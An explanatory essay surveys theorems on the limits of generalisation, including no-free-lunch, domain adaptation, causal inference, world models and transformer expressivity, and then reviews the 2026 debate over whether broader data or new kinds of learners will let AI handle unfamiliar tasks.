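The no-free-lunch theorem is true, but it may matter little in practice, because the problems we care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how simple data are by the length of the shortest program that produces them. At most about one in a million of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the list. Real data usually compress much more than that.

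Neural networks also tend to be biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for photographs could still learn from tables of data on airline delays and advert clicks that had been rearranged into pictures. GPT-3 gave higher probability to simple number sequences, and so did language models whose weights were still random.

A learner that prefers simple rules can still choose one that fails when conditions change. For example, grass can be a simpler clue that a picture shows a cow than the cow's outline. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems from out-of-distribution failures. The theorems are therefore a poor explanation of why a particular chess network plays badly on strange boards.

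### How much worse can a model get?

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, puts a ceiling on a model's error under new conditions. They call the old conditions the source domain and the new ones the target domain. The theorem is about yes-or-no questions. For any rule in the set that the learner can choose from,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

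The divergence uses the rules available to the learner to measure how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Each pair of rules disagrees at some rate in each domain, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single available rule can achieve.

If a model is wrong on 2% of source cases, half the divergence is 30%, and λ is 1%, its target error is at most 2% + 30% + 1% = 33%.

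To see why, suppose the best joint rule is wrong on 0.5% of cases in each domain. Wherever the model and that rule disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.5% of source cases. Their rate of disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher in the target domain, or 32.5%. The model can be wrong on a target case only if it disagrees with the best joint rule or that rule is wrong too, so its target error is at most 32.5% + 0.5%, or 33%.

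The 33% is an upper bound on the model's target error. With the same three numbers, the actual error could be 33%, 5% or zero.

We can estimate the divergence without any answers from the target domain, for instance by checking how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of inputs apart. But we need some of those answers to calculate λ, which may be the term that matters most. If the target domain has the same pictures with the answers "cat" and "dog" swapped, the divergence is zero. But every rule's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%, so λ is 100% and the ceiling is useless.

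The ceiling is also of little use for very flexible networks. If the available rules include two that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, half the divergence is 100%. The ceiling is then at least 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate, even though the network might do well.

Some researchers try to reduce the divergence by training networks to represent inputs from both domains in similar ways. Suppose the old inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the answer is "yes" above 0.5, while the new inputs are numbers from 2 to 3 and the answer is "yes" below 2.5. Subtracting 2 from the new inputs makes the two sets identical, but the rule that was perfect on the old numbers now gets every new one wrong. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove with a counterexample that similar-looking inputs and a low source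 error don't guarantee success.

### New cases without answers

A learner often has plenty of examples with answers from the old domain but only inputs from the new one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions allow learning to succeed in that situation. By the ceiling above, it is enough to assume that the inputs look similar in both domains and that one available rule does well in both. Many researchers instead rely on covariate shift, the assumption that the right answer to each input stays the same. The paper proves that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two assumptions.

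Similar inputs and unchanged answers are not enough to guarantee accuracy on new cases. Suppose 1,000 evenly spaced points lie on a line. The training cases are the odd-numbered points, all with the answer "no", and the new cases are the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so a learner that can only choose a cut-off point on the line can barely tell the sets apart. No point is in both sets, so no answer changes. But the correct answers for the even-numbered points could be all "no" or all "yes", and the learner's data are the same either way. Whatever it answers, it gets at least half of those points wrong under one of the two possibilities.

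Most people would expect the even points to be "no" as well, and they would usually be right. The theorem shows that this expectation is an extra assumption, since neither similar inputs nor unchanged answers imply it.

Success on new data isn't guaranteed either when a single rule is accurate on both the training data and the new data, and the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a drug worked for everyone in a trial, but all the participants were under 80 and the new patients are all over 80. Suppose also that the drug works for all of the new patients or for none. Then either "it works at any age" or "it works only up to age 80" is right about both groups, but the trial can't show which.

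The same paper examines the popular remedy of giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" above 0.9. The learner has to choose one cut-off and answer "yes" below it and "no" above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gets 10% of the old examples wrong. Now suppose all the new inputs are above 0.9.

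| Method | Its answer to the new cases | Error if they are all "yes" | Error if they are all "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all old examples equally | No | 100% | 0% |
| Count only old examples above 0.9 | Yes | 0% | 100% |

New inputs without answers can't show which method to use, but more of them can sometimes help. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But they also describe settings in which most of those examples don't need answers, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

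In the examples of the points and the drug, a single answer from the new domain would show which possibility was true, because only two were left. Real problems usually leave more possibilities, so more answers are needed. The impossibility paper notes that people, animals and machines clearly adapt to new domains in practice, which suggests that the domains they meet are usually related in ways that help them adapt.

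### Why watching is not enough to learn causes

Inferring causes is a special case of the same problem, and it matters for tasks unlike the training data because many new situations arise when someone intervenes. Suppose half of the patients in a hospital's records took a pill, and 80% of those who took it recovered, compared with 20% of the rest. Both explanations in the table fit these records equally well.

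| | The pill works | The pill does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the pill | A random half of patients | The half with a mild illness |
| Recovery with the pill | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% |
| Recovery if everyone has to take it | 80% | 50% |

A model trained on these records could predict recovery rates in similar records perfectly, but even with a million more records it could not determine what would happen if the hospital gave everyone the pill.

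Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which concern seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. For almost any system of causes, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Experiments also almost never settle every question about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. "Almost never" here means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

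Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is still possible to learn about causes. An experiment can show the effect of doing something. If the hospital decided by coin toss who gets the pill, and the pill works, 80% of the patients who got it would recover, compared with 20% of those who didn't. If the pill does nothing, 50% of both groups would recover. Observations can also be enough when we already know part of the causal structure, such as which factors influence who takes the pill.

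The theorem makes Pearl's objection to curve fitting precise, but the limit depends on the kind of data, not the method of learning. A statistician with only the hospital's records would face the same limit. Language models have more than records like these, since their training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. Reinforcement learning, which Bareinboim and colleagues place at the level of doing, also lets a model act and see the results.

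*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from a description of observations. In one family of systems with n variables, a short description can answer every question about observations, but covering interventions too requires extra information that grows in proportion to n². The paper offers this as one reason why training on observations doesn't necessarily teach a model the effects of interventions. The researchers constructed that family as a worst case, so the gap could be much smaller in ordinary problems.

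### Robust agents must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a learner that copes with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, and gets a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone then changes the world, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without further training.

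The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether one of the hospital's patients will recover, without seeing the patient. We tell it that with probability q the patient has to take the pill, and that otherwise something will prevent recovery. A good agent bets on recovery when

q × (recovery rate if everyone has to take the pill) > ½

If the pill works, that rate is 80%, so the agent switches to betting on recovery once q passes 62.5%. If the pill does nothing, the rate is 50%, and betting on recovery is never the better choice. We can therefore work out the pill's effect from when the agent changes its bet. Richens and Everitt use mixtures of changes like this one to recover every causal relation among the variables that affect the reward.

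If the agent always makes the best decision, this gives the exact causal model. If its decisions are slightly worse, this gives an approximation whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall in reward, while the shortfall is small. The converse also holds, because anyone with a good causal model can use it to choose well after any of these changes.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the state of the world, and it has exceptions for a few finely balanced environments. An agent that copes with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in the causal model, but not that the agent reasons about causes in any familiar sense.

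Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment by making random decisions, and so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms to judge the patients' risks correctly. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge.

Together with the result about observation, this means that no training method can guarantee that a learner with only observations and no causal assumptions will cope with all of these changes, because such a learner can't work out the full causal model. That limit is fundamental, but it applies to doctors as much as to neural networks, and both can overcome it in the same ways.

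### Agents that can reach many goals

A similar theorem concerns new goals instead of a changed environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve goals made of up to n steps, in an environment where actions have uncertain results. They show that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first action can estimate the probability P of each result. The error is at most

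√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ measures how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. For a perfect agent and a result with a probability of 50%, the estimate is within 0.1 when n is 51 and within 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as "this result happens at most k times in n tries" and "it happens more than k times". The goal the agent pursues shows which is more likely, and repeating this for different values of k reveals the probability of the result. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action are an exception, since they don't need to have learned these probabilities.

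The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although an agent that acts at random gives less accurate estimates. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

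Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks gave good directions from an incoherent map, but detours made them fail, so they don't contradict these theorems. The theorems show that a model that has learned habits but not how its world works can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals, but they don't show that neural networks can't learn this. Richens and colleagues say that the ability to generalise depends on learning how the world works "for any agent, natural or artificial".

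### Recent theorems about language models

Two recent papers present their results as limits on language models, but parts of their arguments apply much more widely. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats a prompt as a channel that can carry only limited information. When there are more possible tasks than prompts can distinguish, some tasks must be indistinguishable to the model, and no amount of data or scale can remove the resulting errors.

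For example, a 10-bit prompt can distinguish at most 1,024 tasks. If there are 2,048 equally likely tasks and each needs a different response, a model can get at most half of them right from that prompt. A person given the same 10 bits would do no better. A longer prompt would help, and Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory could too. Ordinary prompts can be thousands of words long, so the harder problem is often that the user left out something relevant.

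*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that five weaknesses, including made-up facts and worsening reasoning, will persist however large models become. It draws partly on proofs from computability theory that no computer program can solve certain problems in every case. These proofs rule out a program that is always right about everything, but they don't establish how common errors will be. They are compatible with a model that gets one answer in a billion wrong and with one that gets every second answer wrong.

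### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Other theorems do depend on a model's design. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many calculations it can do one after another. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results show that transformers that don't write out their reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the layers can get wider for longer inputs and each component can check whether enough of its inputs are 1.

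If five cups in a row are rearranged according to a long list of instructions, working out their final order seems to require following the instructions one after another. Researchers widely believe that the general problem lies outside TC⁰, although nobody had proved this when *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discussed it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the problem for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer with more layers could handle longer lists, but some lists would always be too long for it.

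Written reasoning avoids this because the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first instruction swaps the first two, the model writes BACDE. If the next instruction moves the last cup to the front, it writes EBACD. Each step needs only the latest order and the next instruction, however long the list is. More generally, the 2024 paper proves that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T components can.

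The table shows how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes. The exact results depend on details such as how precisely the transformer stores numbers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | The cups problem, and any other task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states |
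| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The results for about log n and about n steps come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for a fixed power of n. Transformers can also add steps by repeating their layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such transformers can do any fixed calculation that written reasoning can, with as many repetitions as there are written steps.

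These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The 2023 paper points out that its limits on what a transformer can compute also limit what it can learn. It also proves that transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps, but notes that this doesn't show a model will learn to use those steps well.

The limit on transformers that don't write out steps also doesn't explain why they have had trouble multiplying longer numbers or deciding whether longer strings contain an odd number of 1s, because both tasks are in TC⁰. The limit depends on the calculation a task requires, not on whether the task is new. A transformer that couldn't write anything down would still fail on long enough lists of cup instructions, even after practising on millions of lists, while a new game may need only a short calculation for each move.

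## Would more data be enough, or is a different kind of learner needed?

A learner needs extra information or the right assumptions to get past the limits in those theorems, and researchers disagree about where these should come from. Some expect them to come from much wider training. Others think today's networks waste most of their training data, and want a learner that gets more out of each example. A third group wants to build more structure into the system. Events in 2026 favour wide training for good performance, but they don't show that models learn as efficiently as people. Models that write and run programs also supply much of the structure critics asked for.

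### Making unfamiliar cases familiar

The simplest remedy for a gap in the training data is to fill it. The best-studied example is CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images. For most image classifiers, researchers could predict accuracy on altered pictures from accuracy on ordinary ones, because the relationship was close to a straight line. CLIP did much better on altered pictures than this pattern predicted. But it differed from earlier models in several ways at once: it had far more training images, it learned from captions instead of category labels, and its training objective was to match each picture to its own caption.

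Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. They found that the choice of images explained most of CLIP's advantage, while the number of images, the captions and the loss explained little or none. Switching from ImageNet, a collection built around a list of categories, to YFCC, a broader collection of Flickr photographs, made a substantial difference. Captions helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that CLIP does worse on sketches after training only on natural images, which supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion.

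The data have to be more varied, so "more data" is a slightly misleading name for this position. Another million ordinary photographs would probably have done little for CLIP.

More varied training data may help a model even on tasks the data doesn't include. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, a transformer trained on a few rules could only choose among those rules, while one trained on tens of thousands could work out new ones. If language models behave the same way, their training doesn't have to include every future task. This is probably the best reason to expect that broad training will be enough.

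The best reason to doubt that more data would be enough is the amount needed to cover rare concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) compared how often a concept appears in a model's training data with how well the model recognises it in pictures. Accuracy rose by equal steps only when the number of examples grew exponentially. If each tenfold increase in examples added 8 percentage points, for instance, going from 40% to 80% would take five tenfold increases, so a concept with 100 pictures would need 10 million. Concepts that never appeared in the training data had the lowest accuracy.

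Real examples of some things are scarce. Nobody has 10 million photographs of a rare orchid, for instance. Companies can generate artificial examples instead, which works best in fields such as mathematics, where software can check them. But more examples may not help with every task in the same way. Recognising an orchid depends largely on having seen one, while working out the rules of a new game may depend less directly on data.

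### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text. He argued that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so a lower score is better.

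*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports an average next-token loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

The research organisation METR found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

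These figures are strong evidence that models are still getting better at prediction, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase, which they had not seen, but they had trained on an enormous amount of other code. The test therefore consists mostly of new examples of a familiar kind.

Models can also become more capable without getting much better at predicting text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity scores although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which log-perplexity doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability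 scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and adds Anthropic's own falling loss curve.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with the loss beginning to fall much faster while two broader indices of ability, ECI and MCI, stayed on their earlier trends. On 5 December METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

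Researchers also disagree about why the loss fell so quickly. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the speed-up is a one-off. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the rapid fall is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

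Better training methods or more computing power could also have caused the fall, so none of this shows that broader data did. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that progress will continue than that broader data will drive it.

### How much practice does a person need?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is how models learn. In a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that the field was returning to an age of research.

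A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million words in 15 years. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. Sutskever accepts that a teenager knows much less than the model, but says that teenagers know what they know more deeply and don't make the same mistakes.

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun has argued that by the age of four, a child's eyes have taken in at least as much raw data as the largest language models read. By that measure, people may learn from different data rather than less. Evolution could also have given people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and uses it to explain how a teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. But people also learn algebra and programming from relatively few examples, although our ancestors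 did neither, so he concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning than models do.

That argument is plausible but not decisive. Algebra may rely on older abilities, such as handling language and keeping track of objects, and people also take years to learn it.

Sutskever also suggested why models did so well on tests but made silly mistakes in practice, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, because companies choose many of the models' training problems with the tests in mind. Most people would expect a student who does well after only 100 hours to have a better career.

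Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this account. It found that progress had sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up. If that is right, practice on other tasks did not carry over well enough to speed up progress there. But the five-attempt limit might hold back even a model that had learned a more general skill.

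OpenAI's loss has fallen rapidly since Sutskever took this position, which makes it hard to argue that the first stage of training had little room left for improvement. He had expected the data for that stage to run out, but he also said that a new recipe might get more from it, which may be what happened. His claim about efficiency is almost unaffected, because OpenAI has not shown that its newer models need less data.

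Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever was silent in August, but that an investor said SSI would launch its first model within days. The article cites unnamed experts who believe the model can update its weights while it reads a document, but their belief is weak evidence that SSI has solved the problem. SSI is also pursuing large-scale computing, and in July it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

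### Learning from about a thousand puzzles

Some researchers test data efficiency by training small networks from scratch on ARC puzzles, with no web text. These networks have much less to learn from than a language model, so a high score is better evidence of efficient learning.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined HRM, a small network with an unusual two-level design. The design mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well. Much of the performance came from letting the network revise its answer several times, especially during training. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each puzzle as a picture and uses a standard image network, called VARC here, with test-time training.

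| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, trained on one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 32% | 2% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| VARC | 60.4% | – |

(ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, while Vakde used public ones, so small differences between them mean little.)

These scores show that neural networks don't always need a huge training set. When Vakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%, so more than half of its success depended on what it had learned from other puzzles. When Vakde encoded each cell's position in one dimension instead of three, the score fell to 24%. Much of the result therefore came from a person's choice of how to represent the grid, just as the idea of treating a grid as a picture came from VARC's designers.

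All the ARC-AGI-2 scores are very low. The networks seem to make good progress when a thousand puzzles cover the concepts they need, but little when a puzzle combines those concepts in several steps.

Vakde similarly argues that language models had learned to solve one kind of puzzle and not to reason in general. They had learned to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but their scores collapsed when ARC-AGI-2 appeared. This conclusion goes too far. People take about ten times as long on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so we would expect even a good general reasoner to do worse on them.

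### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more to the fact that models stop learning after training than to the amount of data they learn from. The September 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* summarises his position as a claim that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get. On this view, learning continually, as animals do, would require a new design with no separate training phase.

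Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulator, so whatever a model learns will be an approximation that it has to keep correcting.

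A serious objection to relying on wide training is that no one can collect data about things that don't exist yet. A company can collect data about every current product, but not about one a competitor will launch next year.

A network can keep learning by updating its weights, but training on new material often makes it lose old skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns chess and then trains only on Go may soon play chess badly, because both games use the same weights. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, but it has not yet done so.

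The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of Sutton's claim. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen and used them in later levels without any change to its weights. It kept what it had learned in its preserved reasoning and notes.

But those games take a person about 20 minutes. Someone who has done a job for two years has learned thousands of small things, many of them hard to put into words. A model relying on notes would have to write them all down and find the right one when it needed it. Notes work well for a rule such as "the red key opens the left door", but they would probably work less well for sensing when a customer is about to cancel an order.

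### Predicting what matters

LeCun has argued for years that language models plan badly because they lack a good world model. In 2022, he proposed a different design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

Suppose a network is given a video of a ball rolling behind a sofa and has to predict what comes next. A network that predicts every pixel must also predict how each leaf outside the window will move, which is impossible and irrelevant. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) first turns the video into a more abstract summary, then predicts the summary of what comes next. The summary can leave out the leaves and still include the ball. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of several options and picks the one that would bring it closest to its goal.

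Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, gives this idea some support. It trained on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar lab should pick up objects and put them down.

This is a good result from very little robot data, but it depended on a huge amount of video, so it is also partly a success for wide training. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games also weaken the claim that language models can't build a world model of something new. But those games are much simpler than a kitchen because a short list of rules can describe each game completely, and LeCun's design is meant for a world in which no such list exists.

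### Rules written as code

Symbolic AI represents facts and rules as explicit code instead of weights. Marcus has long argued for combining it with neural networks, and Case and Danger made a new argument for this in 2026. Their puzzle-solving program, AlexNot, has no neural network and costs about $0.000035 per puzzle. They also combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The neural system alone had scored 24% and AlexNot 13.33%, but on different sets of puzzles, so we can't measure the gain from combining them by comparing these scores.

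A version of AlexNot for numerical data rediscovered known equations from physics, biology and business in small, noisy samples. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network failed to produce this kind of result. A correct formula also continues to work beyond the range of the examples.

Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Like Pachocki, they treat understanding as a form of compression. Pachocki wants to compress an enormous body of text into weights, while AlexNot compresses a few examples into a short program that a person can read.

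In one important sense, models that write and run programs already combine the two approaches. In Marcus's example, a network miscopied odd binary numbers because every training example ended in 0. A model can now write a one-line program that returns its input, and this program copies odd numbers correctly even if nobody has tested it on one. In Koplow and colleagues' experiment, running code raised the success rate from near zero to near 100%.

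However, the neural network still determines which program gets written. If its interpretation of the task is wrong, the program will correctly carry out the wrong rule. Tests can catch some of these errors, but people can't inspect how the network arrived at the program the way they can read every step of AlexNot's reasoning. Current models should largely satisfy someone who wants symbols for exact calculation, but someone who wants a system whose reasoning people can check has good reason to be dissatisfied.

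The 2026 results also make it doubtful that models need separate symbolic software for every new task. Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness where it could not run code. It used compact notes for a similar purpose instead, which suggests a network can learn to use something like symbols without anyone building them in.

### Observations that would separate the views

Most of the evidence so far is ambiguous because companies change the data, the computing power and the training method at the same time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the amount of computation used in training. A plot against the amount of data would be even more useful for this question, and OpenAI could presumably make both already. If a 2026 model needed a tenth as much text as GPT-4 to reach the same loss, the learner itself would have improved, whereas if it needed just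 as much, the gains would have come from scale.

Another approach is to hold the training data constant and compare learners. Vakde proposes banning synthetic puzzles from the first two ARC tests so that the tests measure efficiency. If a larger but ordinary transformer then solved most of ARC-AGI-2 after training on a thousand puzzles, the argument for a new kind of learner would look weak. If only systems with symbolic search could do so, Case and Danger's argument would be much stronger.

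Sutton's claim needs a longer test. A company could give two copies of the same model a job that lasts six months. One copy would keep notes, and the company would update the weights of the other. If the copy with notes stopped improving after a few weeks while the other kept improving, learning on the job would require changing weights. The company would also have to check that the second copy had not lost its older skills.

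In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil makes two predictions for 2027 that bear on LeCun's view. He expects AIs to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If ordinary language models manage both, it will be hard to argue that they need a different kind of world model. If only systems that learn to predict video can fold the laundry, LeCun will have been right about the physical world. To tell a better learner from one that has only practised more, testers should use games released after the models' training ended and clothes the robots have never handled, and companies should disclose how much similar practice the models had.
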